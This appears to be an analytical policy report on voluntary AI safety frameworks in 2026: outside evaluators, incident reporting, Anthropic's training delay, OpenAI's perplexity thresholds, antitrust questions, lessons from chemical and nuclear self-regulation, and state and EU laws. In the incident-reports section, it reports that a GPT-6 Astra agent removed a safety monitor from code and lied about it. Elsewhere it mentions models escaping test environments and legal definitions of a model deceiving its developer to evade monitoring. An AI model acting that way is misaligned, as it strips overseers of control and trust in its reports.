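OpenAI's programme partly adopts Anthropic's idea, but Anthropic's example may not be the only reason for it. OpenAI linked the assessments to its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the American government from late September. Transluce plans a second assessment in early 2027, which will help show whether access is growing. It would last about eight weeks and cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

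### Incident reports

OpenAI has kept disclosing unintended behaviour by its models since it published its reporting procedure in September. In October it disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

Anthropic also discloses incidents, but it was doing so before OpenAI published its procedure. Four days before publication, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe, which he blamed partly on imperfect filtering of faulty training environments. He linked to an account the company had already published. No developer appears to have endorsed OpenAI's procedure or agreed to a common format for incident reports.

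Endorsing a reporting procedure takes less time than negotiating access for evaluators, so eleven weeks with no apparent response from rivals counts as weak uptake. Rivals may not have rejected the idea, since a company might publish its first report only when it next has something to disclose.

Companies also have reasons not to publish detailed reports, which can help regulators and people who want to sue. California's attorney general has described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI. A rival that publishes less may look safer even if its models behave just as badly.

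OpenAI's earlier conduct also gives rivals a reason to doubt how complete its reports will be. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI made no report under the European rules about a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software-sharing service. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both incidents happened before the September procedure, and the legal duty was unclear, so neither case breaks OpenAI's promise. But outsiders cannot count the incidents a company leaves out. Embedded evaluators could, if their agreements gave them that job, which is one reason the two offers would work better together.

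### The 14-day wait

Under the rule Amodei announced on 30 November, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that he wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

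The aim is to stop a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Making each model wait before it can help build the next limits how many rounds of self-improvement can fit into a year. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The actual number would be lower, since training and testing also take time.

The short wait probably hinders Anthropic little at present. The company released major models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. If new frontier models finished training at the same interval, each would be unavailable for capability research for about 30% of the time before the next one arrived, and researchers could keep using its predecessor in the meantime. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Anthropic recommends for everyone would be longer than the whole interval, and therefore much more restrictive than the one it has adopted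 alone.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The boundary is hard to draw because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it better at research. Outsiders also can't distinguish exempt work from forbidden work by looking at the computers running it.

By early December, rivals had had only five days to respond, so it was too early to tell whether any would adopt the wait. A company that soon copies the 14-day version will show that it is willing to accept a short delay and a new rule, but it would have to commit to something closer to 60 days to show that it is willing to slow down much.

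### What perplexity measures

OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds relies on a measure called perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the tokens that actually follow. A model that always chooses between ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10, while one that predicts every token with certainty would score 1, the lowest possible value.

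For a text of *N* tokens, let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ be the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually appeared. Then:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

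Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores on 22 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI measured them on parts of its internal code that it kept out of training. The table adds a score from Microsoft and converts each figure to ordinary perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI associates with the score |
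|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | None given |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

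Perplexity has some advantages for this purpose. It can keep falling, whereas models quickly reach the top scores on ordinary tests, and developers can measure it during pretraining, before they turn the model into an agent that can take actions. But a perplexity score doesn't show which abilities a model has. Pachocki expects new ones to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. He says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A limit set above that range would guard against abilities that haven't been identified, and it would be harder to persuade a rival to adopt it than a limit tied to a demonstrated danger.

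### Why the scores are hard to compare

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, and the logarithms for the whole passage add up to 760. The first company's model scores 0.76 if its system divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, and the second's scores 0.95 if its system uses 800 longer ones. A limit at 0.80 would stop the first company but not the second.

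Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that difference, but the companies would still need a common test. OpenAI's own code is an odd choice, because a model trained on code in a similar style has an advantage largely unrelated to its general ability. Outsiders cannot check the results unless OpenAI publishes the test, but models might then be trained on it and score better than they should.

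Companies normally want to report the best score they can, but a capability limit would also give a developer close to it a reason to make its model look worse. The developer could submit an early version, or leave the relevant kind of code out of the training data. An outsider would need access to the finished model and the training records to notice.

Even an honest perplexity score misses part of what a model can do, because reasoning step by step makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Two models with the same score can therefore differ greatly in practice. Pachocki acknowledges this and several of the other weaknesses. In September, the researcher Nathan Lambert had already argued in *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk discussion, that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

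Microsoft is the only company known to have taken up the proposal. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reported that Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, supported it and said MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that a second company can run the test. It is weaker evidence that competitors will accept a limit, because Microsoft has long been one of OpenAI's largest investors, and its model is far enough behind OpenAI's best that a limit near 0.70 would not hold it back soon. A published score from Anthropic or Google would be more informative.

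Nobody has agreed to stop at a particular score, and OpenAI has not proposed one, though it did disclose scores that it regards as commercially sensitive. Until OpenAI names a score to stop at, a rival can endorse the idea without giving up anything, and a rival that stays silent has not refused a specific request.

### Does coordination need an antitrust waiver?

Amodei asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

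The two positions are compatible, because the practices carry different legal risks. A company can admit evaluators, publish incident reports or delay its own research without making an agreement with a competitor. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could see an agreement to slow down together as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which raises serious problems under the Sherman Act, the main American law against such deals. Existing exceptions, including one for joint research, give only partial protection. The law firm also warns of private lawsuits and of directors' duties to their companies, so a government promise not to prosecute might not be enough.

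OpenAI's thresholds carry the most antitrust risk of the practices offered, because Pachocki asks developers to commit to common limits on what they build. OpenAI's statement of 30 November does not mention antitrust law. Altman's answer in September was reasonable for embedded evaluators, but it does not settle whether OpenAI and Anthropic could legally agree to stop at the same score.

Amodei's preferred route, legislation, avoids much of the difficulty. If a law required every developer to wait 60 days, none would need an agreement with its rivals. He also argued that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because legislation is slow.

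### Opponents and the question of motive

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. These responses mainly affect the parts of the plan that need governments, and neither prevents a company from admitting evaluators.

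David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, argued for relying on product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause. In his November essay, Amodei answered that AI companies should remain liable, but that liability alone would not ensure safety. Amodei's case is strongest for the largest disasters, where the damage could exceed what a company can pay.

Other critics think the proposals serve the companies that make them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries tend to acquire regulation for their own benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that pacing would impose costs on newcomers that only established companies can afford. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports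 that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, and that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. The Accenture payment is the more direct conflict, since an evaluator with a large contract has a reason not to offend its client.

The companies had commercial reasons to look responsible that autumn. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and OpenAI was under pressure over the Hugging Face attack. Those motives help explain the offers, but the effect on competition depends on the practice. Anthropic can easily afford six desks for evaluators, but a start-up might struggle to. A limit on capability would restrict the leading companies first and give slower ones time to catch up, so it would be a poor way to keep newcomers out. It would also let the leaders spend less on racing one another, the kind of shared benefit that raises suspicion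 under antitrust law.

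## What happened when other industries tried this?

The chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, Responsible Care, did not make its members pollute less than other companies, and it may have led them to pollute more. The American nuclear power industry seems to have done better with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose inspectors visit every plant. The industry's chief executives hear one another's grades, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. AI companies' frameworks have so far been more like Responsible Care than INPO.

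The chemical industry is the most useful case because it has long records and more than a thousand companies that never joined its program, so researchers could compare members with non-members.

### How Responsible Care worked

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care the following year. The main American trade association adopted the programme in 1989 and required every member to take part.

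The American companies were trying to repair their shared reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies, so an accident at a careless company also hurt careful ones. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

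Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes listed actions for companies to take, such as running a pollution prevention programme, but no results for them to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each company chose its own targets, judged its own progress and sent the association a yearly report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside had to check the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

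### Members improved no faster than non-members

American factories that handle large amounts of certain toxic chemicals must report what they release. King and Lenox used the 1987 to 1996 reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. About 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996. The participants were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

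King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a raw total of emissions would have been misleading. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

Companies were more likely to join if they were dirty for their type of business, in a dirtier branch of the industry, large, or well known. After 1990, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, partly because this method relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident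 that it did no good.

After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 among members. Across the whole industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so someone who looked only at that total would have concluded that the programme worked. King and Lenox suggest that it may have helped mainly by directing public pressure at non-members.

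Their study did not resolve the problem of self-selection. If dirty companies joined because they found pollution hard to reduce, they might have improved slowly even without the programme. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies, from 1988 to 2001.

The researchers looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of a company that must clean up a New Jersey plant because of local pressure. Joining Responsible Care then costs the company less, since it must do some of the work anyway. If it joins for that reason, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member plant, regardless of conditions in Louisiana. The method assumes that the New Jersey clean-up does not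 make it much cheaper to reduce pollution in Louisiana.

On this estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline.

### Joining for cover

King and Lenox think that poor performers joined partly for protection. When all members share a code, outsiders find it harder to identify the bad ones, an effect they call a "smoke screen". After an accident, a member can also argue that it was following accepted practice. If nobody checks compliance and nobody is expelled, a company gets these benefits even if it doesn't do the work. It may even do less than before, because membership has eased the pressure to improve.

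Lenox (2004) adds another explanation, free riding, in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. When self-regulation fails, the whole industry suffers much of the harm, so each company has a reason to leave the effort to others. The emissions data fit all of these explanations but cannot show what managers were thinking.

AI frameworks offer similar cover, since even one that omits most catastrophic risks, as Cohere's does, counts as a framework. But adoption has followed a different pattern, since the companies with the best safety grades all published a full framework, while several with the worst, including DeepSeek and Mistral, never did. This may partly reflect the grading, which gives credit for having a framework.

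### Fewer accidents, perhaps

Responsible Care has a better record on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a cut of 69.3%. The estimate fell to 0.66 when the study instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme.

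The smaller estimate is easier to believe. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of their research, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran count only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants each year, compared with 1.12 for non-members. If the larger estimate were right, members would have had 4.3 per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate for non-members.

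Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to the companies' own costs to explain why the same programme reduced accidents but not pollution. An accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying closer attention. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals involved. Signing a yearly report and facing their peers at regional meetings may have been enough to get chief executives to take cheap, useful measures.

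AI developers have behaved in much the same way. Anthropic kept its weapons filters, which it could sustain, but dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not, which would have been much harder to keep.

### Outside certification made little difference

The trade association eventually brought in outsiders. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the criticism, and the association replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification.

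By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). From 2005, the association required members to be certified by independent auditors. Members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years.

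The published version of that study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which used 1,460 facilities, found no significant effect on accidents either. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, cites a federal report that credited the research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The results of the two certification studies count against that claim, though certification may have had effects too small for them to detect.

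A likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, so a company could pass at any level of emissions. An audit of an AI developer would have the same limit if it only confirmed that the company had followed its own framework, because a company with an undemanding framework would pass easily.

### What gave nuclear inspections their force

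Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards. Rees credits this self-regulation with surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*, the main history of the institute. The title refers to how an accident at one company's plant could threaten every operator.

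*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the American commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO works. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 people studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks at the plant. Some were permanent INPO staff. The rest were on loan from other utilities, so they knew the work and took what they learned back to their employers. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how the plant found and corrected mistakes.

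INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president privately read out every grade to the utilities' chief executives. About 40% of sites got a 1. The chief executive of a site with a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot, and a 5 meant the plant would shut down.

The utilities also insured their plants through a company they owned jointly, which saw their INPO grades and charged lower premiums for better ones. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and none ever tried.

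INPO had the backing of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which ran its own inspections and could close a plant. INPO told the NRC about serious problems. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported safety failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC ordered the plant to close. When the owner proposed a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Even with the NRC's backing, the system took until 1988, more than three years, to deal with this one plant.

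Voluntary schemes have failed badly when the regulator stepped back. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman scrapped the programme in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged how a fall in house prices would affect them. That same year a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash waste, which utilities had been managing under a voluntary plan instead of federal rules.

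### Doubts about the nuclear record

Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over INPO's first 30 years, and workers' exposure to radiation fell. But nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because nearly every operator joined at once, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution.

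The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little rigour and questions whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. INPO keeps its grades secret so that plant staff will speak freely. In 1985 a review commissioned by the industry recommended publicly naming the best and worst plants, but the industry refused. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to disaster. According to later reviews, the operator and the NRC could have prevented this by following their own procedures.

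### Conditions that AI frameworks would have to meet

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who can see what a company does and have no stake in protecting it. The experience of the chemical and nuclear industries suggests five conditions under which adopting a framework changes how companies behave. These conditions are informed guesses, since they come from only two main cases.

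| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | AI frameworks, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders examine what the company does | None required before 2005, then audits of management systems | Long inspections of every plant | Assessors have access at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Chief executives see comparable results | They met, but companies graded themselves | They hear every site's grade | Public scorecards, based mostly on what companies disclose |
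| Bad conduct is costly | The association expelled nobody | Higher premiums, lost jobs, closure | Bad publicity, and a lawsuit against OpenAI |
| Staying out is costly | Most companies never joined | A utility could lose its insurance | Eight Seoul signatories published no policy |
| The company itself benefits | For accidents more than for pollution | An accident anywhere hurts every operator | For some safeguards, but not for long pauses |

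AI developers have made the most progress on inspection. METR's six embedded evaluators at Anthropic have better access than Responsible Care's auditors had. But only two of twelve companies have outside assessors, which is far from the equivalent of inspecting every plant, and OpenAI's assessors are not checking whether it follows its framework.

Like INPO, the Future of Life Institute grades companies, but its scorecards have to rely on what the companies report, while INPO's inspectors had watched the plant at work. A chief executive can dismiss a poor grade from an outside group more easily than one from 20 engineers who have just spent two weeks on site.

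The largest gap between AI safety frameworks and the nuclear industry's system is in penalties. xAI's lapses seem to have done it little harm beyond damaging its reputation, and California sued OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face. INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body, could act on a bad inspection before anyone was hurt.

An AI company can also stay in the scheme and weaken its own framework, whereas a utility could not change INPO's grading scale on its own. King adds that effective programmes have a forum for revising their rules. The Frontier Model Forum gives the large developers something close to that, but each member still decides what its own framework requires.

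### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers could compare thousands of chemical plants, but there are only twelve AI safety frameworks, all different. No statistical method could separate the effect of having a framework from the other differences between companies such as Anthropic and Mistral. An advantage of a small group is that its chief executives can put pressure on one another, as the 26 in INPO's private room did. But government regulation limited competition between the utilities, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete fiercely, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's report.

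The oil industry raised a similar objection when the Deepwater Horizon commission proposed a body like INPO for drilling. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of known designs, while drilling companies keep moving to new sites with new equipment. AI changes even faster. A company that matched the pace of Anthropic's major releases in autumn 2026 would release about 15 models between INPO inspections. Responsible Care took 16 years to require outside certification, and King and Lenox published their results on it 11 years after it began in the US.

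There is also no equivalent of the toxic release reports for catastrophic risk from AI. Chemical companies had to count the same substances in the same units, whether or not they had joined, which let researchers discover that members were doing no better. Capability tests measure what a model could do, which is closer to the amount of poison a factory stores than to the amount it releases. Researchers can't count catastrophes either, because a framework is meant to prevent events that have not yet happened.

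The nuclear industry had a similar problem. Meltdowns are too rare to show which plants are well run, so the industry tracked smaller problems, such as emergency shutdowns, and workers' radiation doses. AI developers could measure how often a model gets out of its test environment, or how long staff take to stop it. OpenAI's incident reports are a start, but companies would all need to use the same format for their results to be compared.

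## What changes when governments take the frameworks up?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The European Union asks for a framework in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The state laws allow fines for a company that breaks its framework, but each company writes its own, and none of the three laws sets a minimum level of safeguards.

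### Did voluntary frameworks lead to the laws?

The best evidence that the frameworks shaped legislation comes from the legislators. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) states in its opening findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses almost the same words. METR and Karnofsky had hoped for this in 2023, when they described voluntary policies as a way to try out practices that law could later require.

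*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives governments more of the credit. It concludes that company practice and regulation developed together from 2023 to 2025, with many of the same companies, academics and campaigners involved in both. Most of the state bills define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and they took their threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, not from any company's framework.

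Stricter bills have failed, including California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill by the same senator.

New York's legislature at first went further than California's. The text it passed in June 2025, which CounselStack reproduces, required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, it also barred them from releasing a model they judged to create such a risk. The final law contains neither rule. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry and brought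 the law close to California's.

The frameworks may have made it easier both to pass a law and to resist a stronger one. Legislators could require what leading companies already did, and companies could present that requirement as the reasonable alternative to stricter rules. New York's retreat fits this explanation, but the stricter rules might have failed anyway. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He did not argue that voluntary frameworks were enough.

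### What each law requires

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Same | Same | Signatories whose models reach 10²⁵ operations or that the EU's AI Office designates |
| What they publish | The framework, and a report with each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | The framework, in summary if necessary |
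| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used them | Same | Independent audit every year | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
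| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in 2027, framework and audits on 1 January 2028 | Code published in July 2025, fines possible from August 2026 |

The three state laws list the same ten topics that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, protection of model weights, and risks from models that a company uses internally. When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. A system card is enough if it contains this information.

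California also requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state could then learn about a dangerous model that a developer has not released. But the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, and the office receives only a summary of the developer's own assessment.

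New York gives its regulator more power. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including additional reporting requirements, and must agree to any change in the schedule for internal assessments. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires large developers to register with the office, renew every two years and share its running costs. A developer that fails to register can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Unlike California and Illinois, New York left out whistleblower protections.

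Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars financial ties between the auditor and the developer, apart from a fee that cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any important departures and assess its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. The audits and the framework requirement both start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the arrangement is untested.

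The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The code of practice describes in more detail how a company can meet these duties. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the Act binds them either way.

The European rules also cover more models and more kinds of harm. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, only three models had passed the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, while about fifteen more fell between that threshold and the lower European one. The true numbers may be higher, because these are outside estimates. The code covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the state laws omit.

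The maximum fines differ greatly for the largest companies. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum would be $1 million for a single violation in California and $300 million in Europe.

### Which incidents companies must report

The states' short deadlines apply to a narrow group of events. California and New York define a critical safety incident in four ways:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this results in death or injury;
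- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The last definition requires no injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit deception. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so the duty to report it would probably depend on whether OpenAI's models had deceived the company in this sense. A model could break into another company's computers without meeting any of the four definitions.

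The European code covers a wider range of incidents than the American rules, though its deadlines are often longer. Companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for certain other harms, including damage to property.

### How a law enforces a company's own text

SB 53 makes a framework legally binding by requiring a large developer to "comply with" it, as well as write it, publish it and put it into practice. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the company "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

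Suppose a framework promises independent testing of every model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the company releases such a model without the testing, the attorney general can seek a penalty. The state has to show that the company did not do what the framework required, but it does not have to show that the model hurt anyone.

If the company first changes its framework to make independent testing optional, the same release would comply. The company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need California's approval for either. Read literally, the deadline would even let a company change its rules, release the model and publish the change afterwards. This would be legally risky, because the law also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance, and the old promise might still be on the company's website.

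A company therefore loses more under the law by breaking a promise than by withdrawing it. But the law does require the company to withdraw the promise publicly and give a reason, which none of the voluntary schemes could compel. New York and Illinois use the same method, with the same 30-day period.

### Do the laws require ambitious safeguards?

Karnofsky has observed that the new laws require companies to have a framework but do not require specific, ambitious safeguards. Williams and Freund also quote him as saying that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely".

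The observation is accurate for California. A developer must describe how it sets thresholds and applies safeguards, but it chooses both. The law does not require filters against questions about weapons, security strong enough to stop a particular kind of thief, or a halt when safeguards fall behind. Even a framework as loosely worded as xAI's might satisfy a law that only requires a company to describe its approach. New York's requirement for detail would make such wording harder to defend, but a company could still describe a weak safeguard in detail.

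Illinois is a partial exception because it requires regular outside audits, which few companies apart from G42 had accepted voluntarily, though Anthropic has a third party review its compliance with its main procedural commitments each year. An Illinois auditor will check whether a company has followed the law and its own framework but, like Responsible Care's auditors, has no duty to judge whether the company's commitments are strict enough.

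The observation fits Europe least well. The AI Act requires developers to reduce serious risks, so a company could not meet that duty merely by obeying a weak framework. The code also calls for outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. But the Act's duties are broad, so their effect will depend on how strictly officials interpret them. None of these laws contains anything as specific as the compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November.

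### The incentive to promise less

If a company promises filters that will block 99% of attempts to get help with biological weapons, and its filters block 97%, it has broken its framework. Another company that promises "appropriate" filters probably hasn't broken its framework if they block 80%, even though it protects the public less well.

SB 53 makes this problem worse in one respect. It excuses a false statement if it was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. That exception covers only statements, so a company that sincerely tries to follow its framework and fails can still face a penalty. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise only what it is sure it can do.

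Vague wording also helps a company after something goes wrong. When critics accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company replied that its framework was ambiguous. Ambiguity protects a company from embarrassment under a purely voluntary system, and under this law it may also protect the company from a penalty.

The fines are too small to explain much caution at a company with billions in revenue, but a lawsuit can do more harm than the fine by exposing internal documents, taking up executives' time and worrying investors. The state laws also don't specify how to count violations, so a company cannot be sure that one broken promise would lead to only one penalty.

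### Separate documents for the law

Two companies now keep their legal commitments apart from their voluntary ones, which is the clearest sign that companies are responding to this incentive. Anthropic keeps its RSP but, as Williams and Freund note, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework.

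Keeping ambitious goals in a separate, voluntary document can serve the public, because it lets a company set goals it can't guarantee it will meet. If a court could punish Anthropic for missing an ambitious goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company might delete the goal. But the promises a state can most easily enforce may then be the ones the company was already sure of keeping.

The separation may not be complete, either. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and both the RSP and the Preparedness Framework could fit that description. A court might have to decide whether a company can choose which of its documents counts as its framework. The ban on misleading statements is also broader than the duty to comply, because it covers claims in any document about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

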